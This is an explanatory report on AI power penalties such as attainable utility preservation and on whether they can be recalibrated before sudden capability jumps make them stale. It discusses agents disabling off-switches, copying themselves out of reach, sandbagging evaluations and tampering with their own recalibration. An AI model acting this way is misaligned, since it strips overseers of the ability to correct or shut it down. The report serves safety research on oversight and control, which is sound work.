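# Sudden capability jumps and whether AI power penalties can be corrected in time

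## What a power penalty measures

A power penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals. It is meant to keep the agent from gathering resources, access or freedom from oversight while it does its job. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave it an exact formula, called attainable utility preservation (AUP), in *Conservative Agency*.

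A power penalty is based on an estimate of an agent's abilities, and such estimates go out of date. Suppose a robot moves crates around a warehouse. In January its engineers estimate how well it could pursue various goals other than moving crates, and they build the penalty from those estimates. They plan to update them in March. In February the robot, which is still learning on the job, discovers that holding a key card against a reader opens a door. Picking up a card that a worker has left on a bench would now give it access to the whole building, but the penalty for doing so is still roughly zero because the engineers set it in January, when the robot didn't know how to use the card.

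Whether the engineers can re-estimate the robot's ability before the difference does any harm depends on how fast they work and on whether new abilities develop gradually over many weeks or appear all at once between two measurements.

### Some terms from reinforcement learning

An agent is the system that acts, in this case the robot's control program. At each time step it is in some state (where the robot stands, where the crates are, who is nearby), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state, a reward function and a discount factor.

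The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t today. If it is twenty steps away, it counts as 0.92 at γ = 0.996, the setting in the main AUP experiments, but only about a millionth at γ = 0.5, where the agent's choices would depend almost entirely on rewards in the next few steps.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. If the policy is the best one for some goal, this value is the *attainable utility* of that goal. A Q-value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts well for the goal afterwards. Every goal has its own Q-values. Picking up the key card may have a high Q-value for the goal "be on the upper floor" but make no difference to the goal "be at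 the loading bay".

### Why designers want to charge for power

Reward functions omit things their designers care about. A designer who rewards a robot for moving a box probably forgets to mention the vase in its path, and no list of forbidden breakages is ever complete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses several general remedies, including penalizing influence itself. Its example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. The robot may not plan to spill the water, but we would still rather it not put itself in a position where it easily could.

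The second reason has more to do with the agent's incentives than with accidents. Money, access and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all have reason to acquire them, which writers on AI safety call instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into theorems about MDPs. It defines the power of a state as, roughly, the best value the agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. It then proves that if the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states with more power. In one of its examples, Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game in a single final state, while avoiding the ghost leaves thousands of other outcomes reachable. So for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its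 long-run average reward avoids the ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the real Pac-Man score.

The worry is that an AI would try to keep an engineer from switching it off. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes (MDPs), and Turner and his co-authors caution that they do not prove that real superintelligent agents will seek power. But the theorems do weaken the obvious reply that one can always turn the AI off. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) responds that plans that avoid shutdown score higher for the vast majority of objectives.

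Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a game with many rounds, in which designers supply a reward, watch the agent make mistakes, and then correct the reward. The attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty is meant to keep the early rounds from permanently damaging the world or the designers' ability to make corrections.

### The AUP formula

The designers choose a set of auxiliary rewards: reward functions that the agent is not supposed to pursue, and that serve only to gauge how able it is to achieve other things. For a state s and an action a, with ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

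Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where i runs over the auxiliary rewards. For each one, take the Q-value of acting, subtract the Q-value of doing nothing, drop the sign, and add up the results. Since Q-values can come in any units, a scale term puts the sum in proportion:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for now. The reward that the agent actually maximizes is then

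R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the assigned task, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the designers set. A larger λ suits designers who are less confident in R.

This example uses the warehouse robot again, with three auxiliary goals and made-up Q-values. The worker is about to come back for the card, so this is the robot's only chance to take it.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Take the card (January estimate) | Take the card (true value in February) |
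|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the loading bay | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Be at the charging station | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Be on the upper floor | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Under the January estimates, taking the card changes nothing, so the penalty is zero. Under the true values, the differences are 0, 2 and 6, which add up to 8. Dividing by the scale of 10 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.536. If the card saves the robot enough time to gain an extra 0.3 of task reward, taking it is worth 0.3 under the January estimates and −0.236 under the true values. A robot maximizing the same formula would therefore take the card if it used the January estimates and leave it if it used the true values.

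Because of the absolute value, the formula penalizes the agent for becoming more able as well as for becoming less able. An agent that is about to be shut off can achieve nothing, so hiding from its engineers to escape shutdown produces a large gain in every auxiliary Q-value. A penalty on losses alone would miss this gain. Penalizing gains makes AUP a power penalty as well as a way to protect vases. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that for an ambitious, highly capable system the power matters more than the vases.

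Turner and colleagues' penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that same step, so it covers what the action changes but not what the agent learns. When training teaches the robot a skill that it could use whatever it does next, the Q-values of acting and of doing nothing rise together, and their difference hardly changes. An action can be penalized for the skill only if it uses the skill in a way that waiting would not, and only if the Q-value estimates already include the skill.

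### What happened in the gridworlds

Turner and his co-authors tested the formula on five levels of gridworlds, which are tiny board-like environments where the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each level contains one side effect that the agent should avoid but that is not included in the reward function. Options, the level with the crate, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues.

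| Level | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | AUP without a model | AUP with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner, for good | fail | pass | pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human | fail | pass | pass |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | fail | fail | pass |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | pass | pass | pass |
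| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a human | pass | pass | pass |

The ordinary learner passes the Offset and Interference levels because it has no penalty, and those levels test for bad behaviour that a badly designed penalty would cause.

The agent earned 1 for completing the task, and the experimenters deducted 2 from a hidden score if the side effect occurred. In each trial they generated 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the board. None of these rewards referred to crates, humans or switches. The weight λ was 0.67. The learner then played 6,000 episodes to learn the auxiliary Q-values, moving at random for the first 4,000. The planning agent used the same Q-values, along with a perfect model of the level that let it look nine steps ahead.

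In Correction, the penalty is far too small even though the Q-values are correct. Take a single auxiliary reward that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing now has a Q-value of 249, because Q-values assume the agent acts optimally from the next step onwards, and it could still disable the switch then. The penalty is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch makes the difference between 250 and nothing. The planning agent instead compares disabling the switch and then idling with idling throughout. After several steps, it is still running in the first case and off in the second, so the penalty is large. A variant of the planning agent that was penalized only for losses of ability also disabled the switch.

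The penalty weight, λ, has a practical upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so the penalty equals the whole scale term and the net reward for finishing the task is 1 − λ. This reward is 0.33 when λ is 0.67, but it is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

Five auxiliary rewards were enough in the Options environment, which is perhaps the most surprising result. If ability at one goal were unrelated to ability at another, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "leave the crate where someone can retrieve it". Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities at different goals rise and fall together. A power penalty also needs this to be true if a few arbitrary goals are to represent all the others. Turner told AXRP that a single auxiliary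 goal was enough in follow-up work on much larger environments.

These boards are small, though, and the learner had thousands of episodes to learn each one. The experimenters also scored the agents at the end of training, when none of them was about to learn something new, such as what a key card does.

### Empowerment and relative reachability

AUP is one of several ways to measure an agent's ability. The oldest one discussed here is empowerment, which does not depend on the agent's goals. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes it as a measure of how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence its world. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry about what its sensors will later register. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor states the agent can reach.

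Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing empowerment but found that it would not quite work. An agent with a button that cuts the power to a million houses gets only one bit of empowerment from it, because it can either press the button or not. An agent whose every move someone writes down has a great deal of empowerment, even if it affects nothing else. Penalizing empowerment could even lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. Turner and colleagues add, in their paper on optimal policies, that measured empowerment can depend on how many steps ahead one looks, and in one of their examples it differs between odd and even numbers of steps.

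*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a high ability to attain goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment. The reverse is not true, because an agent can have unlimited influence over things that are useless for every goal it might hold. The paper studies the power of a human whom a robot assists, but the result also applies to penalties on an AI's power. If a penalty measures low empowerment, the agent's ability to attain goals is limited too, but a high reading may be a false alarm.

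Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, is a much closer relative of AUP. It asks how easily the agent can still get to each possible state of the world, compared with a baseline such as having done nothing, and averages the losses:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with every step it would need to get there. |S| is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. AUP is nearly the same if each auxiliary reward is for reaching one particular state, except that the "max" in relative reachability ignores gains. In tests with an off-switch, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized only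 for losses disabled the switch when the baseline was an agent that had done nothing since the start, while agents penalized for changes in both directions left it alone. Relative reachability in its original form therefore measures side effects and is a poor choice for penalizing gains in power.

AUP and relative reachability both measure changes in what the agent can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises this, since people presumably care about what they themselves can still do. Turner defended the approach on AXRP on largely practical grounds, saying that designers know what actions their robot has, while a human's actions are hard to write down.

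### Measured power and real power

Turner and colleagues show by example that the best possible policy is the wrong measure of power for an agent with limited knowledge. In a similar case, buying the right ticket would win any reader next week's lottery, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win. They offer a second definition of power that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

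One example is an environment with five possible end states, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). An agent that knows nothing acts at random. If each end state carries a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2, the average of one draw. Once it has learned to reach the three easy end states, it can pick the best of them, and its power is 3/4. If it somehow learns about the last two as well, its power is 5/6. The agent's power grows with its knowledge, even though the environment stays the same.

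In this report, *real power* means what the agent could achieve if it tried, with its current skills and knowledge. *Measured power* is the estimate of the agent's ability that the penalty uses. In 2013, Salge and colleagues similarly distinguished an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own approximation of it, which a poor model of the world can skew. When the warehouse robot learned to use the card in February, its real power rose, but its measured power stayed at the level the engineers had set in January.

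*Recalibration* means re-estimating the agent's power and using the new estimate in the penalty. Both steps are necessary, because a new estimate doesn't change the robot's penalty until it is put into use. The *recalibration window* is the time between a rise in real power and the point at which the gap between real and measured power becomes dangerous. For the robot, the window opens in February, on the day it learns to open doors. It might close when the robot has gone so far into the building that the engineers can no longer reliably switch it off. A recalibration in March is early enough if the robot gets that far in April, but too late if it does so within a week of learning to open doors.

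The AUP formula assumes correct Q-values, so it has no term for errors in them. But agents learn Q-values from experience, and the values can become outdated when the agent changes. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges to its correct value, but only once the Q-values have nearly converged. To guarantee that the penalty is off by less than ε, they need every auxiliary Q-value to be within ε/(2n) of its correct value, where n is the number of auxiliary rewards. With 30 rewards, that is ε/60. The proof also assumes a finite world that the agent explores forever, and it puts no limit on how long the penalty may be wrong before it converges.

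## How an agent's estimate of its own power falls behind its ability

An agent that learns by trial and error has to learn from experience what it is able to do. Turner and colleagues' agent keeps a table of Q-values for each of its 30 auxiliary rewards and one for the penalized reward, R_AUP. It chooses its actions from the R_AUP table but computes the penalty from the other 30. If the warehouse robot finds a new use for a key card, the penalty can't reflect it until the auxiliary tables change, and they may change later than the table that guides the robot's actions.

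### How the agent updates its estimates

Each time the agent takes an action a in state s and arrives in a new state s′, it makes the same correction to every table:

target = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

new Qᵢ(s, a) = old Qᵢ(s, a) + α · (target − old Qᵢ(s, a))

The target is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best next action a′, according to the current table. The learning rate α controls how far the entry moves towards the target. Turner and colleagues set α to 1, so the target replaces the old entry. In the R_AUP table, the reward includes the penalty, which the agent calculates from the current values in the auxiliary tables, including any errors in them.

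Each update changes one entry per table, the one for the action the agent has just taken, so new information travels backwards one step at a time. Suppose the card on the bench is three steps from a crate behind a locked door and ten steps from the upper floor. The first time the robot reaches the upper floor, only the last step of the trip gains value for the goal "be on the upper floor", and on the second trip the step before it gains value too. It takes about ten trips before picking up the card has any value for that goal, but only three before it has value for moving the crate. In between, the robot has learned to use the card for its job, but the table that should produce a penalty for picking it up still gives that action no value.

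This can last much longer than seven more trips, because the robot now has little reason to make them. It picks up the card, goes to the crate and gathers most of its experience on that route. The method can learn about goals the agent isn't pursuing, but only from places the agent visits.

Turner and colleagues' training schedule avoids most of this problem. The 4,000 random episodes at the start gave the auxiliary tables a long time to improve before the penalty affected where the agent went. After that, the agent mostly took the action with the highest penalized Q-value and explored at random about a fifth of the time. The auxiliary rewards also covered every state on the board, so the agent never had to find a single distant payoff like the upper floor. A robot that keeps learning on the job doesn't get another 4,000 random episodes every time it picks up a skill.

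The discount factor, γ, also affects how long the auxiliary values take to learn. On the Options level, which has the crate, performance was best at a γ of about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute the fall to the extra experience needed to learn far-sighted auxiliary values. When γ is low, the auxiliary values depend so heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving brings a large penalty. Designers want far-sighted estimates because a key card is useful mostly for what it makes possible later, but those estimates take the longest to learn.

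Even when the auxiliary tables are right, the agent's behaviour may not change at once, because the R_AUP table keeps the penalty from the last time the agent took an action until the agent takes it again. The robot might therefore have to pick up the card once more before the updated penalty discourages it. For an action like disabling an off-switch, even one repetition may be too many. Turner and colleagues' convergence proof follows the same order, with the auxiliary values settling first, then the penalty, then R_AUP, and finally the Q-values that guide the agent. To bring the Q-values within ε of correct, the proof first needs R_AUP to be within ε(1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.996 that is ε/500, so a small error in the penalty can have a large effect on the Q-values.

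### The key card in numbers

The following illustration uses made-up Q-values and one auxiliary goal, being on the upper floor. The weight λ is 0.67, and taking the card earns a task reward of 1. Because there is only one auxiliary goal, the scale term is the Q-value of doing nothing.

| Situation | Take the card | Do nothing | Penalty | Task reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values, only one chance to take the card | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.36 | −4.36 |
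| Stale values for the same situation | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.665 |
| True values after the robot learns a skill it can use either way | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

With the true values, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.8 / 0.1, or 5.36, so the robot leaves the card alone. With the out-of-date values, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.335, which is sixteen times too small, so the robot takes the card.

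In the last row, the estimates are fully up to date. The robot has learned to pick the lock with a piece of wire from its own toolbox, so it can get upstairs almost as well without the card. Its ability to reach the upper floor if it does nothing for now has risen from 0.1 to 0.85. Taking the card adds only 0.05, and the penalty is about 0.04.

Recalibration therefore fixes the stale row but not the last one. It can even lower the penalty. Taking the card adds 0.05 in both rows, but the scale term has risen from 0.1 to 0.85, so the penalty for the same gain is now less than an eighth as large. An agent that has become much more able incurs a smaller penalty for each further gain of a given size.

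### Planners, trained policies and outside evaluators

How far the estimate falls behind depends on where it comes from.

A *planner* chooses actions by using a model of the world to search through possible futures. If it estimates its power with the same search, one discovery can raise its ability and its estimate at the same moment. For example, once the robot's model includes the fact that cards open doors, the search finds the way to both the crate and the upper floor, and the penalty rises before the robot reaches for the card.

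However, the planner has to search as thoroughly for the auxiliary goals as it does for its task, which takes a lot of computation with 30 of them. Turner and colleagues' planning agents avoid this by looking up, at the end of each search, the auxiliary Q-values that the agent without a model learned earlier. This is harmless on a board that never changes. But a warehouse planner built this way could foresee itself standing in the stairwell with the card, and then look up the value estimated in January for standing in the stairwell. A planner also has the problem in the last row of the table. When it learned to pick locks, its estimates of both options would jump, and the difference between them would stay small.

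A *trained policy* is a fixed rule, such as a neural network, that turns situations into actions. The penalty shapes the policy's behaviour only during training, so if the engineers re-estimate the robot's power afterwards, the robot behaves as before until they retrain it. But a policy's abilities can change without training. For example, a large language model can learn to use a tool from instructions in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

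Turner has since cautioned against treating reward as the goal of a trained agent. On his account, reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network, and the resulting agent needn't care about reward or penalties at all. A robot trained under a power penalty may have learned to leave cards on benches without learning anything as general as "don't gain access". If it later discovers that a piece of wire opens the door, the habit may not extend to wire. But habits have an advantage over estimates, because the robot may go on leaving cards alone even when the Q-values for cards are badly wrong.

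An *outside evaluator* is a separate team or program that tests the agent and sets the penalty from the results. Designers could combine one with a planner or a trained policy. The warehouse engineers who measure the robot in January and March are outside evaluators. Their estimate changes only when they run a test, and only if the test involves the new skill, so it can't jump with the robot's ability. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) suggests that choosing the tests is hard. In its experiments, the accuracy of language models varied widely even between prediction tasks from the same dataset, so success on one was weak evidence of success on another. This is less encouraging than the gridworld result, in which five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect a crate.

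An outside evaluator doesn't have to rely on what an agent believes about itself, but the agent might still underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, point out that to hit a chosen low score, the agent has to know which questions it could have answered. If it is overconfident, it will score lower than it meant to, and they think that with the models they tested, the shortfall would be large enough for evaluators to notice. They also warn that models could quickly get better at judging their own abilities.

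### How well language models predict their own success

An easier way to estimate an agent's power is to ask it. A language model can state its chance of success before every task, faster than any outside test could estimate it. If a goal gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and we ignore discounting, its attainable utility is the probability of success. The model's prediction then serves as measured power, and its actual success rate is the closest observable proxy for its real power.

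Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They first asked each model how likely it was to solve a task, warning that failure would have bad consequences, and separately had it attempt the task. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so more capable models aren't reliably better at judging their own ability.

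An agent that overrates its power can still penalize itself too little, because the penalty depends on the difference between two estimates. With the key card's true values of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 5.36. If an overconfident robot predicts 0.95 with the card and 0.75 without it, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.2 / 0.75, or about 0.18. By overrating what it can do without the card, the robot underestimates how much the card adds. A penalty based on self-reports therefore needs a model whose predictions are right on average and that can also tell what it can do from what it can't.

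Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on longer jobs. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to several files, and had three models attempt them. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at several stages. It could read the code but not run it. These are the average estimates:

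| Model | Actual success | Before starting | Three-quarters through | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting show how a self-report can become useless. If a model predicts 99% for nearly everything, a key card can raise its prediction by at most one percentage point.

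Claude Opus 4.5 three-quarters of the way through is the only case in the table where a model underestimates itself. The drop in estimates during a run was of little use for predicting success, because estimates fell by similar amounts in runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed. Claude's fell slightly further in the successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues also checked how often a model gave a higher estimate to a task it solved than to one it failed, which would happen half the time by chance. Before starting, the rate was 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini. All three rates were a little lower after the models saw the finished work, though with only 100 tasks those drops could be chance.

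Some of the error is easy to remove if one has the results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment that fits predictions to outcomes reduced the average gap between stated confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment needs outcomes from the current model, so one fitted in January would go out of date along with January's Q-values. It also can't help a model that gives the same estimate to tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

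How the error changes with difficulty matters more for a model that suddenly improves. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, but nearly all of them were underconfident on the easier sets, which covered science trivia and reading comprehension. In the hardest version of another test, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34.2% but were right only 9.6% of the time. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people. One explanation is that difficulty affects success directly but confidence only loosely, so confidence rises too little on easy questions and falls too little on hard ones. The models stated their confidence along with an answer, so the study is indirect evidence about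 predictions made before an attempt.

Models' predictions before they attempt a task show a similar pattern. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. Each model lowered its prediction for the harder tasks, but by less than its success rate fell. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), all twelve models overrated their ability on hard tasks by 17 to 60 points, though Claude underrated its ability on standard tasks by about 8. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked how often they succeeded.

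These studies compare easy tasks with hard ones, whereas a capability jump makes a hard task easy for the same model. If confidence responds as weakly to a change in ability as to a change in difficulty, a model will tend to overrate itself before a jump and underrate itself just after it, when the penalty most depends on an accurate figure. This is an inference, because none of these studies followed a model through a jump. It suggests that a record of overconfidence is poor evidence that a model's self-reports will be too high just after a jump.

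### Whether feedback and training keep self-estimates current

In a second experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models overestimated their own ability even after seeing their results. The researchers offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and repeated this with 512 different sequences. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The models saw the outcome of every contract they accepted, and the prompt instructed them to learn from their failures. By the end, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

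Some models changed their behaviour much more than their predictions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, although its stated chance of success had dropped only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, which leads the models to turn down many more contracts after a small loss of confidence. Anyone monitoring the stated chance of success could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

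In a third experiment, models worked through 499 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and re-estimated their chances of success after every call. All of the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

Training a model to assess itself can also change the ability it is supposed to assess. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so checking the predictions against the original behaviour overstated the models' self-awareness. The training also did not consistently improve performance on questions about capability.

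Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing a stale estimate directly. They had six small models attempt each question five times. They labelled a maths question solvable if the model got it right at least once, and a multiple-choice science question, where guessing is easier, if it got it right at least three times. They then trained each model to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question itself or hand it to a stronger system. The labels stayed fixed throughout, like January's Q-values in the warehouse, but the researchers measured each model's ability again after training.

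When the researchers trained the models simply to reproduce the labels, the models kept on average only 34% of their earlier performance in maths and 20% in science. In one model tracked during science training, the self-assessments increasingly matched the old labels while the ability those labels described declined. A second method used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its decision agreed with the label and penalizing it when it didn't. With this method, the self-assessments stayed in line with what the models could do.

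This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models trained by reinforcement learning kept about 100% of their performance. The old labels were probably still right for most questions, so a self-assessment that merely matched them would have looked up to date. Yang and colleagues also tried a separate probe that judged the model without altering it, but it was less accurate, scoring about 0.70 in maths on a scale where 1 is perfect, against about 0.85 for reinforcement learning. In a capability jump, the labels would be wrong in the opposite direction from those for the models that lost their skills. They would still mark questions as too hard after the model had learned to solve them, and a model trained to agree with them would understate its own power.

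## How far power can grow before a correction arrives

Even if a test measures an agent's power perfectly, the result becomes less accurate as the agent improves. The error grows larger before the next correction if the agent improves faster, if the developers test it less often, or if they take longer to turn a test result into a new penalty.

### A timing model

The model below is this report's own illustration and uses made-up numbers. In it, an agent's real power doubles every D months. Its developers measure that power every T months, then need another d months to work out and apply a new penalty.

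Suppose the warehouse engineers test the robot at the start of January, April, July and October, and each update takes them a month. The January test sets the penalty from the start of February. The April test doesn't affect the penalty until the start of May, so on the last day of April the robot is still running on January's estimate, which is then four months old. The estimate in use is never older than T + d months, and by that age real power has outgrown it by a factor of

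largest ratio = 2^((T + d)/D)

If power doubles every six months, then just before each update the robot has 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times the power its penalty was set for. The update lowers this ratio only to 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, because the measurement behind the new penalty is already a month old when the penalty takes effect. The ratio then starts climbing again.

The table gives the largest ratio for other schedules, always with one month for the correction.

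| Time for power to double | Monthly tests | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 6 months | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.24 |
| 3 months | 1.59 | 2.52 | 5.04 |

Now suppose the designers decide that the penalty is good enough as long as real power is at most k times measured power. Counted from the day of the measurement, the recalibration window is then

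window = D × log₂ k

where log₂ k is the number of doublings it takes to grow by a factor of k. For k = 2 that is one doubling, or six months for the robot. For k = 1.5 it is 0.585 of a doubling, or about three and a half months. The engineers' four-month cycle is too slow for this, so they would have to test every two and a half months or get the correction done in two weeks. For k = 1.1 the window is only about 25 days. No testing schedule is fast enough in that case, because even with daily tests the penalty would always be a month behind.

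The model treats power as a single number, but a penalty depends on the difference between two Q-values, so it can be much further off than the estimates behind it. In the earlier key-card example, the robot's true chance of getting upstairs with the card was six times the stale estimate, but the penalty was sixteen times too small. The model also assumes that each test finds everything the agent can do. If the tests find only half of it, every ratio in the table doubles.

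Steady doubling is also an assumption. It can't hold for a probability of success, which can't exceed 1, but it suits a quantity such as the length of the jobs an agent can finish. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) cited an increase in that length from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, which works out to a doubling time of under five months.

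### A jump between two tests

Suppose instead that the robot's power stays level for months and then rises fivefold overnight, because it has worked out what key cards do. The ratio of real to measured power is then five until a new penalty takes effect. That takes one month if the jump came just before a test and four months if it came just after one. On average, the robot spends two and a half months under a penalty set for a fifth of its real power.

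Weekly tests would reduce that average to a little over one month. Testing about twelve times as often would cut the exposure by only slightly more than half, because the engineers would still need a month to make the correction. The peak would still be five, because more frequent tests can catch steady growth while the gap is small but can't reduce the size of an overnight jump.

If steady growth continues alongside the jump, frequent testing reduces the worst-case total somewhat. At a doubling every six months, that total is about 7.9 with quarterly tests and 5.8 with weekly ones. It can't fall below five, however often the engineers test.

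So if the designers can tolerate a ratio of two, they have six months to respond under steady growth and no time under the fivefold jump. They would need advance warning of the jump, or a safety margin wide enough to cover it.

Whether a rise counts as a jump depends partly on how often engineers test the robot and how quickly they update the penalty. If the robot took three weeks to become five times as able, engineers who tested every quarter would see a sudden leap. Engineers who tested every day, and updated the penalty within another day, would see fast but steady growth, and the ratio would never go above about 1.17.

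### Why a late correction may not help

An updated penalty affects only the choices the robot hasn't made yet. If the robot has already used the card to get into a server room and wiped the only copy of some records, correcting the penalty in March won't restore them.

Even a corrected AUP penalty can discourage a robot from giving up power that it gained while the penalty was wrong. Suppose the engineers finish their update, so that every Q-value is correct, and find the robot carrying the card. The formula compares each action with doing nothing in the robot's present situation. The robot already has the card, so keeping it incurs no penalty. Handing it back would lower the robot's Q-value for reaching the upper floor from 0.9 to 0.1. The formula penalizes losses as well as gains, so with a λ of 0.67 the penalty for returning the card is 0.67 × 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.6.

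The engineers can take the card away unless the robot has already used it to prevent this. An agent that disables its off-switch, or copies itself to a computer its developers don't know about, may make any later correction impossible. In the timing model, d would then be infinite. Because one such action is enough, the average size of the gap over a year is a poor measure of whether a penalty has worked.

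How much a shorter exposure helps depends on how often the agent gets an opportunity to do something irreversible. Suppose the robot takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a one in 10,000 chance of presenting such an opportunity, and its outdated penalty is too weak to stop it. The chance that it gets at least one opportunity is about 10% within a day, 50% within a week and 95% within a month. Reducing the exposure from four months to two and a half would therefore make almost no difference, but reducing it to a day would lower the risk to about 10%. If the chance per action were one in ten million, the risk would be roughly proportional to the time, at 1.2% over four months and 0.75% over two and a half, so any reduction would be worthwhile.

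Few actions are irreversible in themselves, though. Engineers can change locks and cancel passwords if they learn in time that they need to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes Claude, says in passing that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. One of the policy's risk thresholds covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind systems used heavily inside AI companies, which might be able to manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about how safe they are. The equivalent for a power penalty would be an agent tampering with its own recalibration.

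Other frameworks also consider how quickly harm would occur and whether it could be reversed. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to track an ability only if, among other criteria, the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement abilities as meeting the criteria. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the factors to consider under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers include whether a risk could materialise faster than mitigations and whether the damage would be hard or impossible to reverse.

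### How often developers have to look again

These frameworks set out when developers should reassess whether a model has dangerous abilities. They don't cover power penalties, but this reassessment is the nearest existing practice to recalibration, so its timing gives a rough idea of T.

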